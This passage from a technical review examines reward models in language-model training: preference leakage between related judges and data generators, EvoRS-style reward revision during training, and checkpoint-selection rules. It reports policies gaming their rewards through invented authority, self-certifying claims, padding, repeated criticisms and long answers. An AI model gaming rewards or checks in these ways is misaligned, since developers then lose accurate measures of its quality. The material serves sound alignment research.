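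The paper asks how reliably this sharpening works when a model has only n sampled pairs to learn from in each round. It makes these assumptions:

- The ideal updated model is one that the training process could produce.
- Every model in the series gives its favourite answer a probability of at least c, for every prompt.
- The favourite always leads the runner-up by a margin of at least γ in log-probability.
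- The KL penalty is weak, with β no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is then, with high probability, at most about

$$\frac{S + D_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{c}}, \qquad D_T = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the starting model's favourite answer, so a model that always gives its favourite 50% has a $\kappa_0$ of 2.

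The term $D_T$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while $S$ stays fixed. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start, whereas a single round can fail. They also prove that in some hard cases, one round must fail on a share of prompts that grows with $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$.

Their definitions support a weaker conclusion. The minimum c covers the starting model as well as the later ones, so $\kappa_0$ is at most 1/c. Therefore $D_T$ is at most $S$, and extra rounds can at best halve the bound. For example, with 10,000 pairs per round, c = 0.01, $\kappa_0$ = 100, and γ and δ both 0.5, the bound is 0.80 after one round and 0.44 after three, and it never falls below 0.40. A very unsure starting model still weakens the guarantee, because it forces c to be small.

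The simplified reward also differs from a written grade in that it usually favours short answers, because each extra word multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one. By contrast, the models Yuan and colleagues trained wrote longer answers every round.

A more basic limit is that the theorem does not include H, people's preferences. The "optimal" answer in the proof is whichever one the model itself finds most probable, and Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds aren't meant to fit an external preference. Huang and colleagues state that sharpening is useful only if a model's most probable answers tend to be its best ones, and they test this assumption on tasks with known solutions. The theorem holds even where the assumption fails, so if the answer that started at 50% is wrong, three rounds still raise its probability to 98%.

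## Preference leakage: when the judge is related to the source of the training data

Using a separate judge breaks the closed loop of self-rewarding training, but a separate judge isn't always an independent one. Developers often have a strong language model write their training data, then use the same model or a close relative to evaluate the result. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe how this can inflate scores. Their account involves three models:

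- The generator writes or labels the training data.
- The student learns from that data.
- The judge scores the student's answers.

Preference leakage occurs when a student model scores higher because its judge is related to the model that generated its training data. The student picks up the generator's habits of style and format, and the judge tends to score answers with those habits highly. If the home-repair team fine-tunes on answers that a GPT model wrote in numbered steps, a GPT judge may favor numbered steps just as the team's reward model did, even after the team has stopped using that reward model.

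The researchers tested three relationships between a judge and a generator. They can be the same model, one can inherit from the other (by being fine-tuned from it or trained on its answers), or they can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

### A score based on swapping judges

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from the pretrained versions because the instruction-tuned ones might already have been trained on other models' answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the fine-tuned models in pairs, on AlpacaEval 2 and on 500 harder questions from Arena-Hard.

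Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of generator $i$. The preference leakage score for a pair is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student, as a percentage of that average. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%. The average is 45.95%, so GPT-4o's excess is 9.15/45.95, or 19.9%. Gemini's student got 63.2% from Gemini and 44.9% from GPT-4o, an average of 54.05% and an excess of 16.9%. The leakage score is the mean of the two excesses, 18.4%.

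When there are no ties, the formula simplifies to $D/(4A(1-A))$, where $D$ is the gap between the judges' win rates for one student and $A$ is their average. If the students are about evenly matched, the score is close to the gap itself, which is 18.3 percentage points here. The score doesn't show how much each judge contributed to the gap. If the true win rate were halfway between the judges' two figures, each judge would be overrating its own student by about 9 points.

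The table gives scores averaged over the two benchmarks, including those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers added later.

| Pair of generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
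| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

A score near zero could mean that neither judge favours its student, or that the two judges have similar preferences and overrate both students equally. Human comparisons on 100 questions suggested that Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least, with GPT-4o in between, so the near-zero score for the GPT-4o and Llama pair doesn't show that GPT-4o is unbiased.

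### How the bias varies

For the other tests, Li and colleagues used only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. To test inheritance, they had a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini write the training data for a new Mistral student. The original teacher, GPT-4o or Gemini, then judged the new student.

| Relation between judge and generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
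| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

Most of the bias survived an extra generation of training. It was much smaller between models in the same family, but the last row probably understates the bias of older relatives, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges and their random errors can hide a bias.

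The bias also grew with the generator's share of the training data. The researchers kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied one generator's share from 10% to 70%, filling the rest with human-written answers or answers from many other models. They found no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared. Leakage was also stronger on subjective questions, such as writing tasks, than on mathematics.

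### Writing answers and labelling them

Leakage depended heavily on how the generator's preferences reached the student. Supervised fine-tuning on the generator's answers gave a leakage score of 23.6%, while DPO gave 5.2%. Using four of the generator's answers only as examples in the student's prompt gave −2.7%.

The DPO result suggests that a generator causes less leakage by labelling answers than by writing them, at least over a single stage of training. It doesn't show that DPO itself protects against leakage, because the generator's role changed too. The student first learned from human-written answers, then wrote its own pairs, and the generator only chose the better answer in each pair.

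Labels can still carry a judge's traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of made-up syllables or numbers, which a judge scored. The judge was usually the student's own base model, prompted or fine-tuned to like a particular animal. The student saw none of the judge's writing, and the rules blocked the animals' names. In 17 of 48 experiments, the student's preference nevertheless moved towards the judge's animal, relative to a run whose judge liked a different one.

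The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. But Kim and Choi also found that a judge's preference for rude or harsh answers could transfer to the student's own answers. They detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. Sharing a base model between judge and student is therefore a risk in itself, even when the judge supplies only scores.

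### Can judges recognize their students?

Judges mostly failed to recognize their students' answers. Li and colleagues asked each judge which of two answers came from its own student. GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and Llama 30%, compared with 50% for guessing. But a small classifier trained on labelled examples identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. The students clearly had distinctive styles, even though the judges couldn't connect those styles with themselves.

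Rewriting the answers to remove style but keep the content cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. These experiments used a newer Gemini as the judge.

A judge could favour a familiar style without recognizing its source. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how predictable each answer was to judges from four open model families. On average, judges gave each token about twice the probability in answers from their own family. Adjusting for predictability reduced the statistical effect of family on their verdicts by 61%. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference. That explanation would fit leakage well, though, because a student trained on GPT-4o's answers probably writes text that is predictable to GPT-4o.

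### Ruling out other explanations

A judge's preference for its own text can't directly explain the leakage scores, because the judges never scored their own answers. That preference and leakage may still share a cause, since the student has learned to write like the judge.

A real difference in quality is harder to rule out. If GPT-4o's student is better and both judges are equally accurate, their win rates agree and the leakage score is zero. But if one judge is less reliable, the score can be positive without any favouritism. Suppose people would prefer Gemini's student 70% of the time. If Gemini's judgments match that rate and GPT-4o chooses at random, giving each student a 50% win rate, the leakage score is 21%.

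Guessing can't explain the AlpacaEval result in the worked example, though, because random errors alone wouldn't lead both judges to give their own students more than half the wins. GPT-4o's 55.1% is about three standard errors above an even split. The judges must have applied different criteria to the answers, but their disagreement doesn't show which one was right.

Awuni and colleagues first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for others. Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi almost unbiased, but this was mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. They then held the answers fixed and compared judges. All four families got more support from their own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The effect remained after adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the answers, but the two annotators agreed only 66.5% of the time, so this control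 could have missed small differences in quality.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) combines both kinds of control. It measures how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the corresponding excess for six control judges. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points. The same calculation would work for student models, and would remove preferences that AI judges generally share but people don't.

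A judge's ordinary mistakes on hard questions can also look like favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tested this by replacing a judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. Judges often chose that answer too, and only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. Li and colleagues did not run an equivalent test with answers from unrelated student models.

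A small test from October 2026 found no clear leakage. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small student models on 1,000 to 3,800 examples of dental hygiene coaching written by Claude Sonnet 5. They expected leakage to raise scores from a Claude judge, relative to those from GPT-6.1 Sol, as the number of examples grew. No quality measure showed this pattern in both student models.

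That test could easily have missed leakage. Claude wrote all the training data at every size, so the students may have picked up its style from the first 1,000 examples. Both judges also had a Claude-written reference answer when scoring correctness and completeness, which could have made the GPT judge favour answers like Claude's.

### Choosing a replacement judge

Suppose the home-repair team trained its policy against a reward model that had learned from a GPT model's labels, then replaced the reward model with a GPT judge for the final evaluation. The judge may correct mistakes the reward model made in copying GPT's preferences, but it will probably share the preferences the reward model copied correctly. If GPT overrates numbered steps, the policy has learned to number its steps and the judge will reward it for doing so.

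Now suppose the team used GPT to write its fine-tuning answers. People prefer the new model to the old one 55% of the time, and the judge's bias toward GPT's style adds 9 points, as in the halfway case above. The team would report a 64% win rate. Much of this bias would cancel if the old model was also trained on those answers, as with errors that checkpoints share, but it would not cancel in a comparison with a competitor's model.

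*GAUGE* (2026) reports a bias that affected scores more than rankings. On a seven-point scale, Claude Opus 4.8 rated agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order.

The team has several possible replacements:

| Replacement judge | Likely benefit |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote or labelled the data | Little protection, especially if it wrote the answers |
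| Another model from its family | Partial protection |
| A model trained on its answers | Probably little protection, despite the different name |
| A model from an unrelated family, not used in training | Good protection against leakage, but not against errors common to AI judges |
| Several models from unrelated families | Also shows whether the result depends on one judge |
| People comparing answers without knowing their source | Best check on style, if they don't share the judge's biases |

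It may be hard to establish whether a judge is related to the source of the training data, because developers rarely disclose everything they trained their models on. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that models with different names can agree because one learned from the other's outputs. Even judges with no such link can make correlated errors, as Anthropic's separately trained reward models probably did.

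Even when the judge is unrelated to the source of the training data, the team must use it only for the final evaluation. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) used one judge to supply training labels and another, from a different family, for the final evaluation, but never for early stopping, tuning or model selection. The researchers call this "leakage-free", but it guarantees only that the second judge's scores did not influence training, and the two judges could still have similar preferences.

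Leakage can also come from the reference text that judges grade against. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) used three judges from families unrelated to either the teacher or the student, and had them grade summaries against the original articles instead of the teacher's answers. The home-repair team could similarly give its judges a repair manual, since a reference answer written by GPT would bring GPT's preferences back into the evaluation.

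Checking an existing result with an unrelated judge can take fairly little work. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the improvement on 12 test tasks was 0.069 according to judges from the agent's own model family and 0.129 according to Claude Opus 4.8. The related judges were more lenient where the two families disagreed, but they didn't exaggerate the improvement. One of the researchers also labelled 48 items without seeing the judges' decisions, and agreed with Claude at least as often as with the related judges.

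If the team has to keep a related judge, human labels can help it estimate and correct the bias. Li and colleagues tested this with human-labelled comparisons involving models trained on GPT outputs. They calculated how often GPT-4 chose a related model's answer when people preferred the other one, minus how often it made the opposite mistake, and found a difference of 17.8 percentage points. Telling the judge to be impartial and paraphrasing didn't help. Adjusting its verdicts using similar held-out comparisons reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

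Paraphrasing does not reliably remove self-preference either. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced a judge's preference for its own answers, but the preference returned when they removed stylistic differences more thoroughly. They suggest that judges can also recognize their own answers from features deeper than wording, and favour them.

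## EvoRS: revising the reward system while the policy trains

An unrelated judge may reveal that a policy has exploited its reward model, but by then the training run is usually over. Anthropic and Meta corrected their reward models between rounds, so each policy trained against a fixed target for a whole run. Gauthier and colleagues point out that by the time retraining corrects the scores of overrated answers, the policy is producing different answers that the reward model can't score reliably. Some systems from 2026 therefore revise the evaluator every few steps during a run.

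As a policy trains, a fixed evaluator can also start giving many of its answers the same score. This matters for the many recent systems that train with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers in a group get the same score, the policy learns nothing from them. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a checklist to a policy's writing before and after 120 steps of training against fixed criteria. The average score rose from 0.88 to 0.95, and the share of groups with identical scores rose from 19% to 53%.

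### What EvoRS can change

EvoRS trains a policy for writing or role-play. Its reward system is a small program called a Reward-DAG (directed acyclic graph), whose steps feed into one another without loops. Some steps score an answer and others combine the scores. A scoring step can rate general qualities from 0 to 1, write criteria for a particular prompt, go through a checklist, or deduct points for flaws. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters does all the scoring.

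The method of scoring can matter as much as the criteria. Twenty answers that relied on invented authority averaged 0.71 with general ratings, 0.96 with a checklist and 0.42 with deductions for flaws. A system that could only reword its checklist might therefore keep rewarding such answers.

EvoRS can also add a penalty as a "guard", which multiplies the main score:

$$r_{\text{final}} = h_{\text{base}} \cdot h_{\text{guard}}$$

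The main score is multiplied by the guard score, which is at most 1, so an answer with a main score of 0.8 and a guard score of 0.5 ends up with 0.4. A faulty guard can wrongly lower an answer's score but can never raise it above the main score.

### From a diagnosis to a new reward

EvoRS considers revising the reward system every five training steps, during which the policy writes 640 answers. The designer, GPT-5.4 working as an agent with a restricted set of tools, reads recent answers together with the scores from each part of the reward system. It looks for scores that favour bad answers, miss a common fault, or no longer separate answers to the same prompt, and it has to find the cause. If scores are too similar, the criteria may be too general and need rewording, or the scoring method may have reached its limit and need replacing.

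The designer then proposes several alternative revisions. It can add, edit or remove steps, but it can't score answers during training or rewrite the underlying code. Software rejects any proposal that contains a loop or has more than ten steps.

The remaining candidates go through a replay test. EvoRS takes recent answers to 12 prompts: three with low scores, three with high scores, three with widely spread scores and three chosen at random. The current reward system and every candidate score the same answers. By default, a candidate is eligible only if it meets these conditions:

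- It scores every answer without an error.
- None of six diagnostic measures, including calibration, bias and hacking risk, gets worse by 0.05 or more.
- The average of its diagnostic measures falls by no more than 0.15.
- Its scores have a standard deviation of at least 0.02 and a range of at least 0.05.

The researchers can also require approval from an AI reviewer. EvoRS adopts the eligible candidate that best fixes the diagnosed failure while preserving the scores of good answers. If no candidate improves on the current reward system, it keeps that system. Training then continues from the policy's current weights, with the reward system fixed for the next five steps. The designer keeps a record of accepted and rejected proposals for later revisions.

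Continuing from the current weights failed for Wolf and colleagues, but their policies trained for 6,000 steps before each correction. Five steps are probably too few for a policy's answers to become uniform.

The replay test uses no human judgement. GPT-5.4 decides what counts as a failure, and the test checks whether a candidate changes the scores as intended without obvious side effects. The designer's instructions include a warning that a good replay result doesn't prove the policy will improve.

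### The revision at step 25

In one writing run, the reward system at step 25 still scored answers in a single stage, using six criteria: purposeful development, necessary specificity, fit between form and purpose, effect on the reader, originality, and control of the prose. The designer found that answers to the same prompt were getting similar scores and that some looked like filled-in templates.

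The winning candidate kept the single step and tightened the criteria for specificity, originality and prose. The new wording penalized unfilled placeholders, unsupported details that look precise, visible word counts, and jarring changes of language or tone.

In the replay test on 48 answers, the candidate ran without errors. The standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.067 to 0.073, and their range from 0.267 to 0.292. These small increases show only that the new criteria separated the answers slightly more. Scores could spread out just as much if the criteria favoured the wrong answers.

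Repairs often had to be revised. In another writing run, the designer added a guard against template-like text at step 15, then adjusted it at steps 20, 35, 40 and 55, largely because flawed answers still got past it. EvoRS rejected another adjustment at step 60 because the penalty had spread to plain and technical writing that wasn't template-like.

### Results against fixed and partly adaptive rewards

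Li, Chen and colleagues compared EvoRS with four other methods, using the same policy, scoring model and number of training steps. RLAIF uses a fixed set of criteria for each task, and RaR uses a fixed set for each prompt. RLER adds criteria during training, while OpenRS writes new criteria for each pair of answers it compares.

The table gives results for a Qwen3 policy with 4 billion parameters. The quality scores are averages from three AI judges, GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. The last column shows how often an AI auditor found shortcuts that might earn reward without improving the writing.

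| Method | Writing quality | Role-play quality | Writing with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% |
| RLAIF | 56.3 | 59.9 | 13.8% |
| RaR | 56.5 | 60.0 | 14.7% |
| RLER | 56.2 | 59.6 | 11.0% |
| OpenRS | 56.4 | 58.6 | 10.1% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% |

The other four methods made role-play worse. EvoRS clearly leads in role-play, scoring higher than RaR on 145 of 194 dialogues. Its lead in writing is much less certain, with 502 wins and 463 losses against RaR.

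With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, the role-play score was 64.5 before training, 62.0 after RaR and 66.4 after EvoRS. EvoRS scored higher than RaR with all three judges, but its gain over the original policy was 2.8 points with DeepSeek as judge, 2.6 with GPT and only 0.1 with GLM. EvoRS also lowered the average scores for human-like behaviour and storyline quality, but raised those for consistency and faithfulness to the character. The evidence that EvoRS avoids the damage done by fixed criteria is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves a larger policy.

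The researchers also used the final reward system from one EvoRS run, unchanged, throughout a new run. The smaller policy's role-play score was 60.6, about the same as with no training. A reward system that suits a policy late in training may work poorly earlier in training, or it may fail once the new policy adapts to it. The uncertainty estimates cover variation between test dialogues but not between training runs, so the exact size of this difference is unclear.

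### How independent the checks were

None of the three judges supplied training rewards, and they scored answers without being shown which method had produced them. However, GPT-5.6-Terra comes from the same model family as the designer, GPT-5.4, so the two may share preferences. Shared preferences probably don't explain the main result, because the smaller policy's role-play gain was 5.2 points under GPT, 4.7 under GLM and 4.4 under DeepSeek. All three judges could still share the kinds of errors that Hossain and colleagues found in judges from different companies.

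Another check was less independent, because one of the three AI models used as judges was GPT-5.4, which had designed the rewards. The models ranked 480 groups of answers without seeing the rewards, and at most checkpoints their rankings agreed better with EvoRS's rewards than with those of the other methods. People ranked 20 of the groups and agreed with the models on 71% of pairs.

Counting repeated sentences requires no judge. Repeated sentences made up 1.1% of the role-play text from EvoRS, compared with 7.0% before training and 15.8% after RaR.

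The audit of shortcuts was meant to be separate from reward design. Before comparing the methods, the researchers read answers from the original model and listed the shortcuts they found. In writing tasks, these were invented authority, claims that an answer met its own requirements, and pursuing one visible quality, such as length, at the expense of others. In role-play, the shortcut was padding with generic dramatic emotion. A separate list covered outright failures, such as leaving placeholders unfilled or taking control of the user's character. The researchers then finalized the lists and hid them from the designer.

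If the designer could see the lists, it could write a penalty for each item, and the audited rate would fall even if the policy had switched to shortcuts that weren't listed. When the designer hasn't seen the lists, a lower rate is evidence that the designer can find faults on its own.

However, the designer may not have been fully separated from the audit. Examples of its guidance list fabricated authority, self-certification and "dimension coupling" as kinds of reward hacking in writing. These closely match the three audit categories, and the role-play guidance likewise warns about generic dramatic padding. Li, Chen and colleagues present this guidance as lessons from the training run, so the designer may have rediscovered the categories. If people who knew the audit wrote any of the guidance, the low shortcut rates are weaker evidence.

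### Recalibrating on human critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) updates its evaluator at every training step, using human-labelled data. The policy is itself a judge that reads two answers, writes a critique and chooses the better answer. A correct choice earns a reward of 1, but the policy can get that by guessing, so it also earns a bonus if its critique makes the same main points as one written by a person.

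Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had human critiques. For the others, a second model, MetaRM, predicts the bonus. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The policy writes critiques for a new batch of pairs.
2. Where human critiques exist, GPT-5 mini compares the policy's critiques with them.
3. MetaRM learns from the results.
4. The updated MetaRM scores the remaining critiques.
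5. The policy trains on all the rewards.

MetaRM therefore learns about the current policy's critiques before its scores affect the policy. This needs no new human writing, because one human critique can serve as the reference for any number of new attempts at the same pair. With a chat assistant, people would have to judge the new answers.

When the researchers froze MetaRM, its accuracy gradually fell during training, while the updated version stayed accurate. Updating MetaRM raised the finished policy's average benchmark accuracy only slightly, from 54.9% to 55.5% for a Qwen model and from 62.7% to 63.6% for a Llama model. Larger updates at each step reduced the Qwen model's accuracy to 54.1%.

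The human critiques also didn't prevent reward hacking. In long runs, the policy learned to repeat the same criticism many times, and its bonus rose while its choices became less accurate. The weakness was in the automatic comparison with the human critiques, and MetaRM learned to predict the results of that comparison. The researchers responded by telling the comparison model to check for repetition.

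### How long a repair stays valid

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when training continues after repairs to the reward function have stopped. Instead of language models, they used simulated control tasks, including traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin treatment. They started each task with a flawed reward function and added a learned correction.

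In every round, the researchers trained a policy on the corrected reward. A simulated labeller with access to the true reward compared the policy's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy, and the researchers used these choices to update the correction. In the insulin task, the original reward put so much weight on saving money that the policy sacrificed the patient's health.

The researchers then trained new policies from scratch on the repaired rewards, for longer than they had trained any policy during the repair. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, performance stayed the same or improved. In the insulin task, the policies were almost optimal at first but got worse with much more training.

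A likely explanation is that the labeller had seen only behaviour that policies reached within the original training time, so longer training could lead to behaviour that the correction did not cover. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

They also prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. But the proof assumes perfect labels and a policy that fully optimizes the repaired reward. A policy that has only reached its step limit can still change if training continues. The same concern applies to EvoRS, because revisions that worked during a 120-step run may not work in a longer one.

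### When the evaluator and policy share a new error

Frequent revision has its own risk. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that an evaluator and a policy can settle on a shared shortcut if they adapt to each other without outside information. The risk is most obvious when a model judges itself, but having a separate designer revise the reward system doesn't remove it.

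Suppose the home-repair team uses EvoRS, and the designer adds a penalty for pointless numbered steps. The policy then starts opening every answer with an unnecessary safety warning, which the designer also tends to favour. The designer does not flag the warnings as a failure, so it proposes no correction. If it revises something else, the replay test may even preserve the high scores of answers with warnings.

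EvoRS could detect this error only from outside the training loop. Its final judges might penalize the warnings if their preferences differ from GPT-5.4's. The hidden audit would probably miss them, because its categories came from the original model's answers, which predate the habit. People comparing the finished policy's answers with the original model's would be more likely to notice them.

EvoRS (Wang, Wang and colleagues) could detect some shared errors during training, because the correct choices and human critiques stay fixed while the policy and MetaRM change. The repeated criticisms were one such error, which showed up as a fall in correct choices. A shortcut that raised the bonus without affecting the choices would be harder to find, as would a bias in the human labels.

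The fixed reference policy had a similar role in the reward-repair experiments. If the trained policy adopts a bad habit in all its behaviour, the labeller can still compare that behaviour with the reference policy's, which lacks the habit. The insulin task showed that this protection ends when the comparisons stop.

A separate benchmark can also reveal a problem that training scores miss. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), the same small set of added weights was trained both to write code and to perform an auxiliary task for the reward. The policy passed more of its training problems but did worse on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Over five rounds, the average length of its training sequences fell from 185 tokens to 95. The cause was probably interference between the two tasks rather than a shared shortcut.

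## Stopping and selection rules that use a second signal

A team can keep a faulty reward unchanged and stop training before the policy exploits it too far. Deciding when to stop requires a second signal. One way to get it is to split the human comparisons into two samples and train a reward model on each. The team then trains the policy on the first model's scores and keeps the checkpoint that the second model scores highest. Anthropic trained such a pair in 2022, but used the second model only to measure how far the two diverged.

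A second reward model helps less the more error it shares with the one used in training. In the earlier example with ten checkpoints, the fifth had the highest gold score (1.15), but the training reward model scored the tenth (0.64) highest. Suppose the second model's score is the gold score plus a shared error that grows by 0.05 for each unit of distance d from the starting policy. The second model then scores the sixth checkpoint highest, and its gold score of 1.12 is only 0.03 below the best. If the shared error grows by 0.15 per unit instead, the second model also scores the tenth checkpoint highest, so using it doesn't improve the selection.

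Splitting the data also leaves each reward model with fewer comparisons to learn from. A team could make the second sample more useful by deliberately making it different from the first, for example by filling it with difficult cases or with answers altered to fool a reward model. A gold-model experiment could compare such designs using a fixed number of labels.

### Is stopping on a score a way of training on it?

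Selecting checkpoints by a second score gives the policy no feedback about how to raise that score, because the team only chooses among checkpoints that training on the first score has already produced. People still disagree about whether this keeps the second score out of training. A sceptic can argue that the selection favours policies that exploit the second score's errors, so the team might as well add that score to the reward.

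Suppose the second model's errors shift each checkpoint's average score by about 0.05 points in either direction, independently for each of the ten checkpoints. The largest of ten such errors averages 0.077 points, so on average, errors can inflate the selected checkpoint's score by no more than that. Adding the second score to the reward would remove this limit. For example, if the second model overrates safety warnings, PPO could teach the home-repair policy to open every answer with one.

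The sceptic has a stronger case when a team repeats the process many times. The largest of 10,000 errors would average only 0.19 points if the errors were independent, but a team doesn't usually try settings at random. It looks at the second score, changes something and trains again, so each change can build on the last. If that goes on long enough, it becomes a slow and expensive way of training on the second score.

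### SPPO: one model labels the data and chooses the settings

Many projects don't use a second signal for stopping or selection. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for three rounds using a method called SPPO. In each round, the policy generated five answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, selected the best and worst for training. They also used PairRM to choose the training settings, based on the average win rate it gave each model on held-out prompts. They chose the checkpoint by a fixed rule, always continuing from the model after one pass through the round's prompts.

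The researchers tuned two comparison methods, DPO and its relative IPO, with PairRM as well. According to PairRM, every method improved in every round, and IPO had overtaken SPPO by the third. Outside measures of the IPO models showed something else:

| IPO round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length (characters) | Accuracy on school maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
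| 1 | 23.8% | 20.8% | 1,693 | 43.8% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 23.4% | 2,660 | 39.2% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 22.5% | 2,760 | 37.5% |

The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited a preference for long answers in PairRM. A team choosing among these rounds by PairRM score would keep the third, but the length-controlled win rate and the maths accuracy are both highest in the first. The raw win rate is highest in the second, so an outside judge can also mislead if it has a similar bias.

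SPPO did much better, with its length-controlled win rate rising from 24.8% to 28.5% over the three rounds, although its settings were also chosen using PairRM. Using PairRM to pick the best of 16 answers from the final model raised the win rate by another 3.6 points, so PairRM's scores still carried useful information about that model's answers. The risk of reusing a preference model in this way therefore depends on the training method. The paper doesn't compare PairRM with another way of choosing settings, so it can't show how much the reuse contributed to IPO's decline.

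### Stopping when answers become outliers

A second signal can measure something other than quality. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure how unusual a policy's answers have become inside a reward model called InfoRM. InfoRM compresses each answer into a list of 128 or 256 numbers and calculates the score from that list. Training penalizes InfoRM for keeping information that doesn't help predict people's preferences.

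The measure compares the current policy's answers with those of the SFT model. If s is the list of numbers for one answer, the squared distance is

$$D^2 = (s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)$$

where μ is the average list for the SFT model's answers and Σ describes how those lists vary. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to a shift in a direction where SFT answers hardly differ. For example, suppose the lists have only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. An answer that is 0.5 away from the average on both gets 25 from the first and 0.25 from the second, so D² is 25.25. If SFT answers follow a normal distribution, only 1% of them have a D² above 9.21, so this answer is a clear outlier.

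The researchers track the share of answers that pass such a 1% threshold. In runs that trained four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters against a standard reward model, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Answers that GPT-4 separately flagged as repetitive, overcautious or off topic tended to be the outliers. Outliers in the standard reward model's internal representation were a much less reliable sign of bad answers.

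Miao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy against a standard reward model and used the outlier share from InfoRM to decide when to stop. GPT-4 rated the stopped policy well above one trained to the end, and above one trained with a KL penalty. The researchers don't specify how large a rise in the outlier share should trigger a stop, so another team would have to choose its own threshold.

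InfoRM supplied no reward in that experiment, but it wasn't very independent of the reward model that did, because both started from the same SFT model and were trained on the same Anthropic comparisons. If a team also trains its policy on InfoRM's scores, the stopping signal comes from inside the reward model that the policy is exploiting.

Distance from the SFT model is also an imperfect sign of trouble. If half the home-repair team's SFT answers had numbered steps, a policy that numbers every answer might produce no outliers, because each answer looks ordinary by itself. A policy that learned to give better advice in an unfamiliar form could set off a false alarm. The measure seems best suited to gross failures such as endless repetition.

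### Choosing by the hardest recent questions

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, propose a rule that needs no extra evaluation, because it uses only the logs from training. To score a checkpoint, they:

1. Take the questions from the last 100 training steps, with the eight answers the policy wrote to each.
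2. Measure the policy's uncertainty about each question, using the average negative log-probability of the tokens in its answers.
3. Keep the most uncertain few percent of questions.
4. Average the training rewards on those questions.

The rule selects the checkpoint with the highest average. The idea is that nearly every checkpoint can solve the easy questions, so the hard ones distinguish better between checkpoints.

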